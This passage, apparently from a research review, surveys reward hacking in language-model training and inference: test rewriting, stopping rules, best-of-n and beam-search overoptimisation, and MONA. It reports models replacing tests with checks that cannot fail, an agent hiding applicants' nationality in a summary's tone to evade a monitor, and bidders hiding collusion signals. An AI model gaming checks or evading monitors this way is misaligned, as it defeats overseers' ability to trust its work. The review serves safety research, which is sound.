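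Wong and colleagues also tried easier training problems, which the base model solved 49 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the hard ones. Without any penalty, all ten runs on the hard problems learned to hack, but only six of ten did on the easy ones. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easy problems. To check whether these had only delayed hacking, they continued the easy-problem runs from 400 to 800 steps and found little change in test-set hacking. This suggests some of the reduction was lasting. But even if difficulty had no effect, a difference as large as ten runs against six would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

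### What changes the timing

The scarcity of reward for honest solutions also mattered in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), which gave Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B permission to rewrite the test function. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but their own solutions failed the checks they wrote. Between about steps 10 and 25, they mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

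After 200 training steps, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9 per cent of test answers and Llama in 78.9 per cent. The number of hacking attempts had fallen by step 20, so a developer who watched only that number might have concluded then that further training was safe.

Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. Lowering the cap from 50 to 10 made hacking return sooner. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did.

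*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied timing on a much larger scale, with 325 training runs on programming problems. Most of the runs used the replaceable test function. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the sampled answers are hacks. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took considerably longer to reach this point than policies that hacked less, whereas in the doubling example a higher initial rate always leads to an earlier onset.

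Several training choices also moved the onset:

- Sampling more answers to each problem could bring it forward. Each step then also used more answers, so an earlier step doesn't necessarily mean fewer answers in total.
- Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems concentrated at the end, where few correct answers compete with the exploit.
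- Four orders chosen with the help of a simulator delayed the onset by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four standard ones. Accuracy before the onset was also 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms.

A lower learning rate may have either prevented hacking or delayed it beyond the end of the run. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset when a run never reaches the halfway mark. At the lower of two learning rates, their simulated and real runs had exactly the same typical onset, which would be expected if none of them reached the halfway mark.

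These studies mostly involve an exploit that works on every problem. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, instead trained Qwen models on about 750 purpose-built programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another. This may explain why Qwen3-4B learned to hack so readily in *Steering RL Training*, where a single exploit worked on every problem and so required little generalisation.

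### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning

A model can also discover an exploit before reinforcement learning starts. In Countdown-Code, a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or edit the files that define and check it. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models on this task by reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, although their reward had the same loophole.

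They then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2 per cent of these, fewer than 200, were hacks that had passed the check. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but several started to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Hacking rates peaked at 80 to 90 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, but stayed below 20 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B and near zero in Llama-3.1-8B.

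The examples also influenced which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always overwrote the checking function, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had not, changed the target number to match the value of its expression.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout. The true reward settled at about 0.78, the highest of any condition they compared. Removing the examples, like the penalties in *Steering RL Training*, changed whether the model hacked without changing the length of the run.

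Penalties also worked here. The exploit rate fell below 20 per cent even when a hack earned 0.75 points, compared with 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a failure. A penalty this mild can work when the model can find the correct solution. On the hard programming problems, where correct solutions were scarce, a hack had to earn less than an honest failure for the penalty to work.

Hacking began when the true reward stopped rising. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the true reward levelled off, and stopping there would have given up little. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, it fell as hacking began. A developer who could see the true reward could stop training in either case, but the proxy reward kept rising, so a developer who saw only the proxy would have had no reason to stop.

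### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule can be applied without monitoring the true reward. In their geometric picture from the first section, policies are points in a flat-faced solid and reward functions are directions. The rule depends on the angle θ between the directions of the proxy and the true reward.

Suppose θ, the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, is at most 30°. Inside the solid, training moves straight along the proxy's direction, so the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it has to bend. If it then runs at 50° to the proxy's direction, it is at most 80° from the true reward's direction, so the true reward still rises. If it runs at 70°, that angle could be as much as 100°, and the true reward could fall. The rule is to stop once the path's angle to the proxy's direction plus the upper limit on θ exceeds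 90°.

This can be checked from the proxy reward, because a larger bend means less proxy reward gained for the same distance. Training should stop before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the gain per unit of distance when moving straight along the proxy's direction. With θ = 30°, training stops once the gain per unit of distance falls below half that maximum. With θ = 60°, it stops below 87 per cent of the maximum, and with θ = 10°, below 17 per cent. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but its formal statement is correct.)

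If θ really is an upper limit on the angle, the true reward can't fall before the stopping point. If the gain per unit of distance also shrinks throughout the run, no other point on the path has a better worst-case result. If it doesn't, the rule may stop at a poor point, but it still prevents a fall.

Because the rule is designed for the worst case, it can stop training that would still increase the true reward. In the example above, a path at 70° to the proxy's direction could be only 40° from the true reward's. Continuing would then increase the true reward, but the rule stops anyway because the information it uses doesn't distinguish this case from the harmful one. This caution explains the large losses of reward mentioned in the first section, which were smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in the true reward matters more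 than performing well.

A developer also has to supply the angle θ and measure how far each update moves the policy in this space. For a large system, estimating visiting frequencies from sampled behaviour can take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The angle is even harder to obtain, and if the developer sets it too small, the result can be as bad as training without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, or from how the reward model was trained.

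One commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' summary of their work doubted that a limit on the angle θ describes the usual problem, citing a British reward for dead snakes that worked as a measure until people began to farm snakes. The replaceable test function is a similar case. Successful hacks would make the proxy and true rewards disagree on fewer than one in a thousand of the base model's answers. A developer who estimated θ from those answers could easily conclude that it was small, although the rewards disagree completely about the answers that training later makes common. Another commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning on language models probably looks very little like the direct movement through the solid that the theory assumes.

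### Warning signs

Without a known limit on the angle, the best stopping point depends on the true reward, which developers usually can't observe during training. *EvalStop* (2026) compares signals that could take its place on a platform that runs many RLHF jobs:

| Signal for stopping | Performance |
|---|---|
| Fixed share of the planned run | Halted 64.5% of healthy runs; 57% of the runs it halted were hacking |
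| Plateau in the training loss | Caught 38.3% of hacking runs; halted 24.7% of healthy ones |
| Score on a held-out evaluation | Halted 1.5% of healthy runs; 98.3% of the runs it halted were hacking |

The fixed limit saved the most computing time. Training loss was a poor guide because it levelled off at similar points in healthy and hacking runs. The evaluation worked far better, but it only approximates the true reward, so it can't detect an exploit that also inflates its score.

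A fixed training limit that works for one exploit may not work for another. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gave its scorers different biases. It dated the start of hacking to the step at which both the gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring answers that exploited the bias were large enough. Policies tended to exploit biases towards a certain tone or certain words early in training, and a bias towards self-praise later.

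*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends watching statistics that developers already collect. It claims that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The signs include less varied outputs, a shrinking spread of rewards, and sudden jumps in KL divergence or gradient size. These rules of thumb are better suited to runs that collapse than to runs with reward hacking, where the proxy reward may never break. For example, the spread of rewards shrinks to zero whether every answer is correct or every answer is a successful hack.

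Wu and Tang looked for signs of hacking in the model's activations. They calculated the average difference in activations between sentences that described taking a shortcut and paired sentences that did not, then used it to score each programming answer. A randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 97 per cent of the time. The average score rose together with the exploit rate, so the score is useful for detecting hacking in progress, but it is unclear whether it could give advance warning.

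A developer who could predict the onset of hacking before training could set the length of the run accordingly. SimHack's simulator tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other answers to each problem, and learns from earlier runs how rewarding one answer changes the rest. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training setups. Its predictions of the typical onset were off by an average of 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for estimates based on five real runs of the larger model. A developer would need to stop well before the predicted onset, since by then half the answers are hacks. The earlier runs also need labels that identify the hacks, so the simulator can't forecast an exploit that nobody has recognised.

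EleutherAI proposes a way to track an exploit while it is still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards the exploit, then let the model finish. They calculate how likely the model was to write those words itself and multiply this by the fraction of completions that are hacks. If the model would write the opening once in a million answers, and half the completions are hacks, it hacks by this route about once in two million answers. A few dozen completions are enough for a rough estimate, whereas ordinary sampling would take millions of answers. The project set out to test, among other questions, whether a rise in this estimate predicts later hacking. Someone has to write the opening words, so the method can only track exploits that a person has already thought of.

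## Does drawing fewer samples or searching less deeply help?

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and optimise only its outputs, by generating several and using a scorer to choose one. Because the model doesn't change, an exploit can't become more common from one prompt to the next. But each extra sample is another chance to draw an answer that the scorer badly overrates.

### Why a larger pool finds rarer errors

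Suppose a scorer correctly ranks the 99 per cent of a model's answers that are sound, but gives its highest scores to the other 1 per cent, which are worthless. Let a sound answer's true reward be its rank among the sound answers, scaled from 0 to 1. Best-of-n returns a sound answer only if all n draws are sound, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. The best of n sound answers has an average rank of n/(n + 1), so the average true reward is 0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

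| Samples (n) | Overrated answer chosen | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

The first few samples improve the chosen answer's rank a lot at little risk, but later ones barely improve it and the risk of picking an overrated answer keeps growing. If a small share p of answers are overrated, the best number of samples is about 1/√p. Cutting p from 1% to 0.01% therefore raises the best number only from about 10 to about 100, where the true reward is 0.98.

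*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

### Four shapes of true reward

Khalaf and colleagues rank a model's answers by proxy reward and examine how the true reward changes along that ranking. The changes at the two ends determine how the average true reward responds to stronger selection.

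| True reward near the bottom of the ranking | True reward near the top | Average true reward as selection strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Falls | Falls | Falls from the start |

Their theorem is too strong in saying that, for any bounded true reward, the average changes direction at most once as the number of samples grows. Suppose the bottom 50 per cent of the ranked answers are bad, the next 40 per cent good, the next 9.9 per cent bad and the top 0.1 per cent good. The chance of picking a good answer is 40 per cent with one sample, 61 per cent with 3, 7 per cent with 30 and 63 per cent with 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking.

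### Softer selection

A developer can rely less on the top score instead of drawing fewer samples. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). When λ = 0, all the answers are equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, it picks the top one 67 per cent of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which picks the best of n samples, where n is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If the proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule nearly matches the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher at the same average proxy reward. A developer could use it to try different penalty strengths without retraining the model, though it would share the penalty's weaknesses.

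Their tuning method, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and finds the setting at which slightly stronger selection would no longer change the average true reward. For best-of-n, a small increase in n moves probability from answers ranked below e^(−1/n) to answers ranked above it. When the average true reward is at its peak, the gain from the higher-ranked answers offsets the loss from the lower-ranked ones. In their toy example, the true reward is highest for answers at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy ranking. The average true reward peaks at 12 or 13 samples, where it is 0.68 of the maximum, and falls to 0.27 at 100 samples.

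Their first experiment used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, written by a small Pythia model. For the proxy, they used the true scores but reversed the order of the best answers. Even when they reversed only the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10 per cent better than ordinary best-of-n at around 50 samples or more. A pool of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one answer from the top 5 per cent.

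The second experiment was more realistic. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a gold model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels flipped. Flipping labels and using less data both made reward hacking more pronounced. In some runs the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was to pick an answer at random. In a few, the true reward recovered at large n.

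In cases where the true reward under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak and then stayed almost flat. Softer selection therefore mainly protected against drawing too many samples, and ordinary best-of-n would have done as well if stopped at the right n.

A test on robots was less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into movements. It tested four strengths of soft selection on 60 cases, with 75 candidates per choice. No single strength was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of scorer error.

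### A pessimistic rule

Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample, which limits how much the scorer's errors can matter. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers. The mean squared error on the chosen answers is then at most nε², so their average error is at most ε√n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 at 100 samples, but at 10,000 samples it is 1, which is already the largest possible error.

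Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, construct cases in which the loss of true reward does grow at roughly this rate. Drawing too few samples can also reduce true reward, because the pool may not contain a good answer. In best-of-n, the number of samples controls both how widely the developer searches and how much the choice depends on the scorer.

Their alternative separates the two. It multiplies each answer's original probability by

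max(0, proxy reward − λ) / β

where the developer sets β, and λ is whatever threshold makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule never picks an answer that scores below λ. Above λ, the weight grows in proportion to the excess score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. This is the exact solution for a χ² penalty, the kind of divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used in training. In practice, the algorithm draws n answers, estimates λ from their scores, and goes through the answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. With enough samples, drawing more brings the result closer to the intended distribution but does not strengthen the selection.

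In the three-answer example from the section on KL penalties, the exploit scores only twice as high as the good answer but is a thousand times rarer. With β = 0.1, the pessimistic rule picks the good answer 99.8 per cent of the time and the exploit 0.2 per cent, whereas the best KL penalty led to the good answer 84 per cent of the time. Even with β = 0.01, the pessimistic rule picks the exploit only 1.1 per cent of the time. With a small enough β, it would still pick the exploit every time.

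Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on mathematics and chemistry questions, using four reward models and up to 8,192 samples per question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from Mistral-7B, with the reward models in order of size.

| Reward model | School maths, best-of-n | School maths, pessimistic | Harder maths, best-of-n | Harder maths, pessimistic |
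|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| Armo-RM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With the weakest scorer, heavy sampling made the model less accurate than giving its first answer, while the pessimistic rule made it more accurate. But the rule's caution was a disadvantage with Armo-RM. On one school problem that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, Armo-RM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so picking the top-scoring answer from enough samples would always have produced a correct choice.

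The comparison favours the pessimistic rule because its β was chosen for the best result, while n was left at 8,192 for best-of-n. When n was tuned as well, the two performed similarly. In theory, the pessimistic rule has a better worst case. If the scorer's error ε falls by a factor of a thousand, the worst-case loss falls by a factor of about a thousand under the pessimistic rule, but only about a hundred under best-of-n, even with the best n.

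These results concern average true reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead use win rate, which is based on pairwise comparisons like those people make when they provide preference data. They prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal by this measure. Because best-of-n can still be hacked, they also propose a variant that provably prevents reward hacking.

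### Searching through partial solutions

Best-of-n scores only finished answers. Beam search scores unfinished ones and spends its remaining effort on the most promising. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, by Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), tested it on competition problems from the MATH benchmark. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the procedure was:

1. Write 16 possible first steps of a solution.
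2. Score each step by the estimated chance that it leads to a correct answer.
3. Keep the best 4 and write 4 continuations of each.
4. Repeat until the solutions are complete, then choose the final answer with the highest total score.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-n on small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256, and it often fell behind. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, while others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, a deeper version, scored each step after writing up to three more. It generally did worst for the same amount of computation. But the extra steps used up part of the budget, so this doesn't prove that greater depth led to more exploitation.

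Snell and colleagues then sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them unaided. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, but best-of-n did not. On the next two levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest, neither made much progress. They suggest that the scorer's judgements on easy problems are already mostly correct, so further search mainly amplifies its errors, while on harder problems the model needs guidance to find a correct answer. Choosing the search method by difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the samples, not counting the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

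Later papers confirm that more search can hurt, but differ on when it does. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), guided search also started ahead of repeated sampling and fell behind as the number of samples grew. In one comparison it lost its lead at 4 samples and was about 20 per cent behind at 32. But here the decline was worse on harder questions, so difficulty alone isn't enough to decide whether to search less. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that wider beams steadily reduced accuracy in two of the three groups of models it tested. In the third group, which included GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy levelled off or fell.

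The quality of the scorer seems to matter more. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was the model's own confidence in its text, and the other was a model trained to judge individual reasoning steps.

| Model | Change from width 1 to 4, own confidence | Change from width 1 to 4, trained scorer |
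|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

Capping beam width would have helped two of the three models with the first scorer but hurt all three with the second, trained scorer. Beams wider than 4 took too much compute to test, so performance with the trained scorer may also peak at some greater width.

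Dalal and colleagues explain the results with a formula for the largest useful pool of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

where Δ is the difference in quality between correct and incorrect steps and σ is the spread of the scorer's errors. If Δ is twice σ, the limit is about 8 candidates, and if it is three times σ, about 91. A modest improvement in the scorer could therefore allow far more search.

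The formula assumes that every candidate's error follows the same bell curve. Under that assumption, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct, so choosing the highest score can't do worse than choosing at random. The losses with Llama and Mistral therefore suggest that scores are systematically too high for some wrong steps, such as fluent but false ones.

Beam search may also make such errors more likely, because it builds new candidates from the highest-scoring earlier ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that their limit on inflated scores still holds when later candidates depend on earlier scores, but only if the scorer's errors meet the same statistical assumptions given everything the search has already found. A search that keeps extending overrated steps could easily violate this condition.

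### Exact search in machine translation

Machine translation provided a clean example several years earlier. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation, and beam search looks for the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed an exact search, which is guaranteed to find it. Each added word can only lower a translation's probability, so once the program has a complete translation, it can discard every partial one that is already less probable.

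They translated 2,169 sentences from English to German. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a human translation.

| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (one candidate) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the model's most probable translation contained no words. A 20-word translation whose words each have probability 0.7 has a total probability of 0.08 per cent, so if the model gives a 0.1 per cent chance to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable. A narrow beam happens to avoid this because it keeps only the ten most likely options at the first word, and stopping is rarely one of them. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) also shows that BLEU peaks at a beam size of 10 and that wider beams produce translations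 that are too short.

Banning very short translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing the log-probability by the translation's length worked much better. On the 48 per cent of sentences where they could run this more demanding search, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Limiting the search to a beam of 10 with the original log-probability was simpler and did slightly better, at 37.0.

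### Trying again until the tests pass

In programming, the scorer is often a set of tests, and the simplest search is to keep generating programs until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when some incorrect programs also pass. Using models from several families, they generated at least 200 programs per task on one benchmark and 50 per task on another. They selected programs with each benchmark's original tests, then checked those programs with much more thorough tests.

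Suppose each attempt at a problem has probability c of producing a correct program and probability f of producing an incorrect one that passes. The first program to pass is then correct with probability c/(c + f), however many attempts the developer allows. A cap on attempts lowers the chance that at least one program passes, but doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

A cap on attempts can still help when problems vary in difficulty. On an easy problem with c = 50 per cent and f = 1 per cent, a passing program is correct 98 per cent of the time, and five attempts almost always produce one. On a hard problem with c = 0.5 per cent and f = 2 per cent, a passing program is correct only 20 per cent of the time. Five attempts produce a passing program in only 12 per cent of cases, whereas unlimited attempts always do. The cap therefore avoids many incorrect programs while losing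 few correct ones.

Stroebl and colleagues found that when the harm from an incorrect program was at least as large as the benefit from a correct one, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. For weak models it could be zero, meaning the developer should not use the model at all. If incorrect programs did no harm, more attempts never made the outcome worse.

Weaker models also produced more incorrect programs that passed the tests. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited tries. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests there would have removed much of it. The errors may often have been unintentional, but selecting programs by test results rewards them just as it would reward deliberate cheating.

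### When a cap on samples is enough

Capping the number of samples works well when the model rarely produces outputs that the scorer badly misjudges and the developer knows roughly how many samples maximise the true reward. A small pool then rarely contains a badly misjudged output but still provides most of the benefit of selection. But developers usually estimate the best number by averaging over many prompts, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know for a particular prompt.

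When the scorer makes errors often, even a very small pool is too large. In the example that opened this section, suppose the scorer overrates a fifth of the answers instead of 1 per cent. The best number of samples is then two, which raises the true reward only from 0.40 to 0.43. If it overrates more than a quarter, choosing between even two answers is worse than taking the first, so the only safe cap is one sample, which leaves the scorer unused.

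Limiting the number of samples also doesn't undo selection that has already shaped the prompt. Wahi reports that automatically revising a system's prompt raised the share of its explanations approved by a judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Every later answer used that prompt, so drawing a single sample would not have avoided the exploit.

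## Does a shorter planning horizon help?

An agent that works in several steps can raise its score by taking an early action that increases the reward for a later one, even if neither action looks wrong by itself. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking when the high score requires at least two of the steps. Shortening the planning horizon might help, because training would no longer credit an early action with rewards that come much later.

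### How a later reward teaches an early action

Suppose an agent writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. A judge gives the tests up to 0.1 points for being correct, without checking how much of the problem they cover. The program then earns up to 1 point for passing them. Suppose also that the agent's program would pass 60 per cent of a varied set of tests, but all of a set that repeats one easy test ten times.

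| First action | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit with the full horizon | Credit with a one-step horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, repeated | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows. Easy tests lead to more reward later, so training makes them more common although the judge scores both sets of tests equally. With a one-step horizon, both sets receive the same credit, so training does not favour the easy one.

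The usual way to shorten a planning horizon is discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. This shrinks distant rewards but doesn't remove them. At γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away keeps 12 per cent of its value, so an exploit that yields 100 points 20 steps away still outweighs an honest action that yields 10 now.

### Training each action on its own

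A one-step horizon would normally make an agent useless at long tasks, because training would never reward it for preparing anything. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore combine the short horizon with an overseer who looks further ahead. They call the method myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, scores how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
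3. Training adds this approval to the action's immediate reward and treats the step as if it were a complete episode. Nothing that happens later changes the action's credit.

At step i of a task that ends at step T, the two methods choose the action that maximises these quantities:

| Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|
| rᵢ + expected value of (γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−i) r_T) | rᵢ + Aᵢ |

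Here rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert, and so is optimal if the expert is.

### Three environments with a built-in exploit

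Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments designed to contain a multi-step exploit. Both methods received the same feedback at every step and differed only in whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions. Wang and colleagues attribute some hacking by agents to rewards that depend only on the final result and leave the steps in between unconstrained. But scoring every step was not enough to prevent hacking in these environments, because ordinary training still learned the exploits that MONA avoided.

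The first environment was the coding task in the example above. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests and then a program, and a fixed copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct. After 300 to 400 steps of ordinary training, both tests and programs looked reasonable, although the tests were already narrower than MONA's. On a problem about capitalising words, the ordinary agent tested only single words or empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about step 500, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It received a high measured reward, above the MONA agent's, but its programs did badly on held-out tests, where the MONA agent's did much better. This pattern held over ten runs of each method.

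Both agents tried the exploit during training, so MONA's result can't be explained just by a failure to discover it. But the judge did not reward wide coverage, so the MONA agent's broader tests probably came from the starting model's habits rather than the judge's approval. Easy tests are also easier to get right, which could push even a one-step agent towards them. The setup was also artificial because the prompt told the model to act as a "bad programmer". Without that instruction, the model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it.

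In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The data were rigged so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. That decision agreed with the applicant's finances in 70 per cent of cases. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

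The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When two applicants had the same finances, it described a Welsh applicant's position favourably and warned that an English applicant's margin was extremely thin. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities and kept everything else the same, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. MONA's score stayed near 0.4 with or without the swap, in all five runs.

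The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point, so an agent can exploit the reward by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other in, and then pushing in the first. In the version that trained a neural network, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent. *Extending MONA in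 Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took these figures from the original study's released data, so they confirm the reported results but do not replicate the experiment.

MONA could also remove the exploit after an agent had learned it. Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as it took to learn from scratch. Stopping training early, by contrast, cannot remove an exploit the agent has already learned.

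Results from a fourth environment were inconclusive because there was no lasting exploit for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, where they could have earned more by agreeing in advance who would win each one. Agents trained in the ordinary way tried several forms of collusion, including signals hidden in the size of their bids, but never settled on one.

### How much comes from the short horizon

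Camera Dropbox is small enough that Farquhar and colleagues could try every horizon from one step to the full 50. The agent blocked the camera more often as the horizon got longer. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon was enough to do the task. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking, even with a lot of noise.

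They also removed the approval altogether, leaving only the shortened horizon. Without it, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. In this environment, then, the short horizon prevented the exploit, while the approval mainly kept the agent useful at horizons too short for the exploit.

The longest safe horizon depended on the exploit. In a version with four boxes, the agent had to place one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the exploit required, the further ahead the agent could plan without learning it. A designer who doesn't know the exploit can't know this limit and has to guess a short horizon to be safe.

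Extending the horizon doesn't always increase the reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total, while one that looks two steps ahead pursues a better second step and ends with −91. A short horizon also can't rule out long exploits, because the first step of one might happen to earn a high reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent is much less likely to stumble on a long exploit this way than to find it by optimising for it.

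In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) changed how later rewards affect the credit given to earlier steps, rather than how many steps back they reach. They trained language models on mathematics with a reward model that scored each step of a solution. Suppose two steps of preliminary thinking score 0.8 each and a wrong calculation then scores −0.5. Adding up the rewards from each step onwards credits the three steps with 1.1, 0.3 and −0.5, so training encourages the thinking and discourages the calculation. Models trained this way learned to write preliminary thoughts without ever solving the problem, and training collapsed early.

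Cheng and colleagues instead credited each step with the lowest reward from that point on, which here gives −0.5 to all three. This made training much more stable and about as effective as checking final answers. Some hacking remained, since adding correct-answer checks for a tenth of the problems reduced it further.

### Exploits that fit in one step

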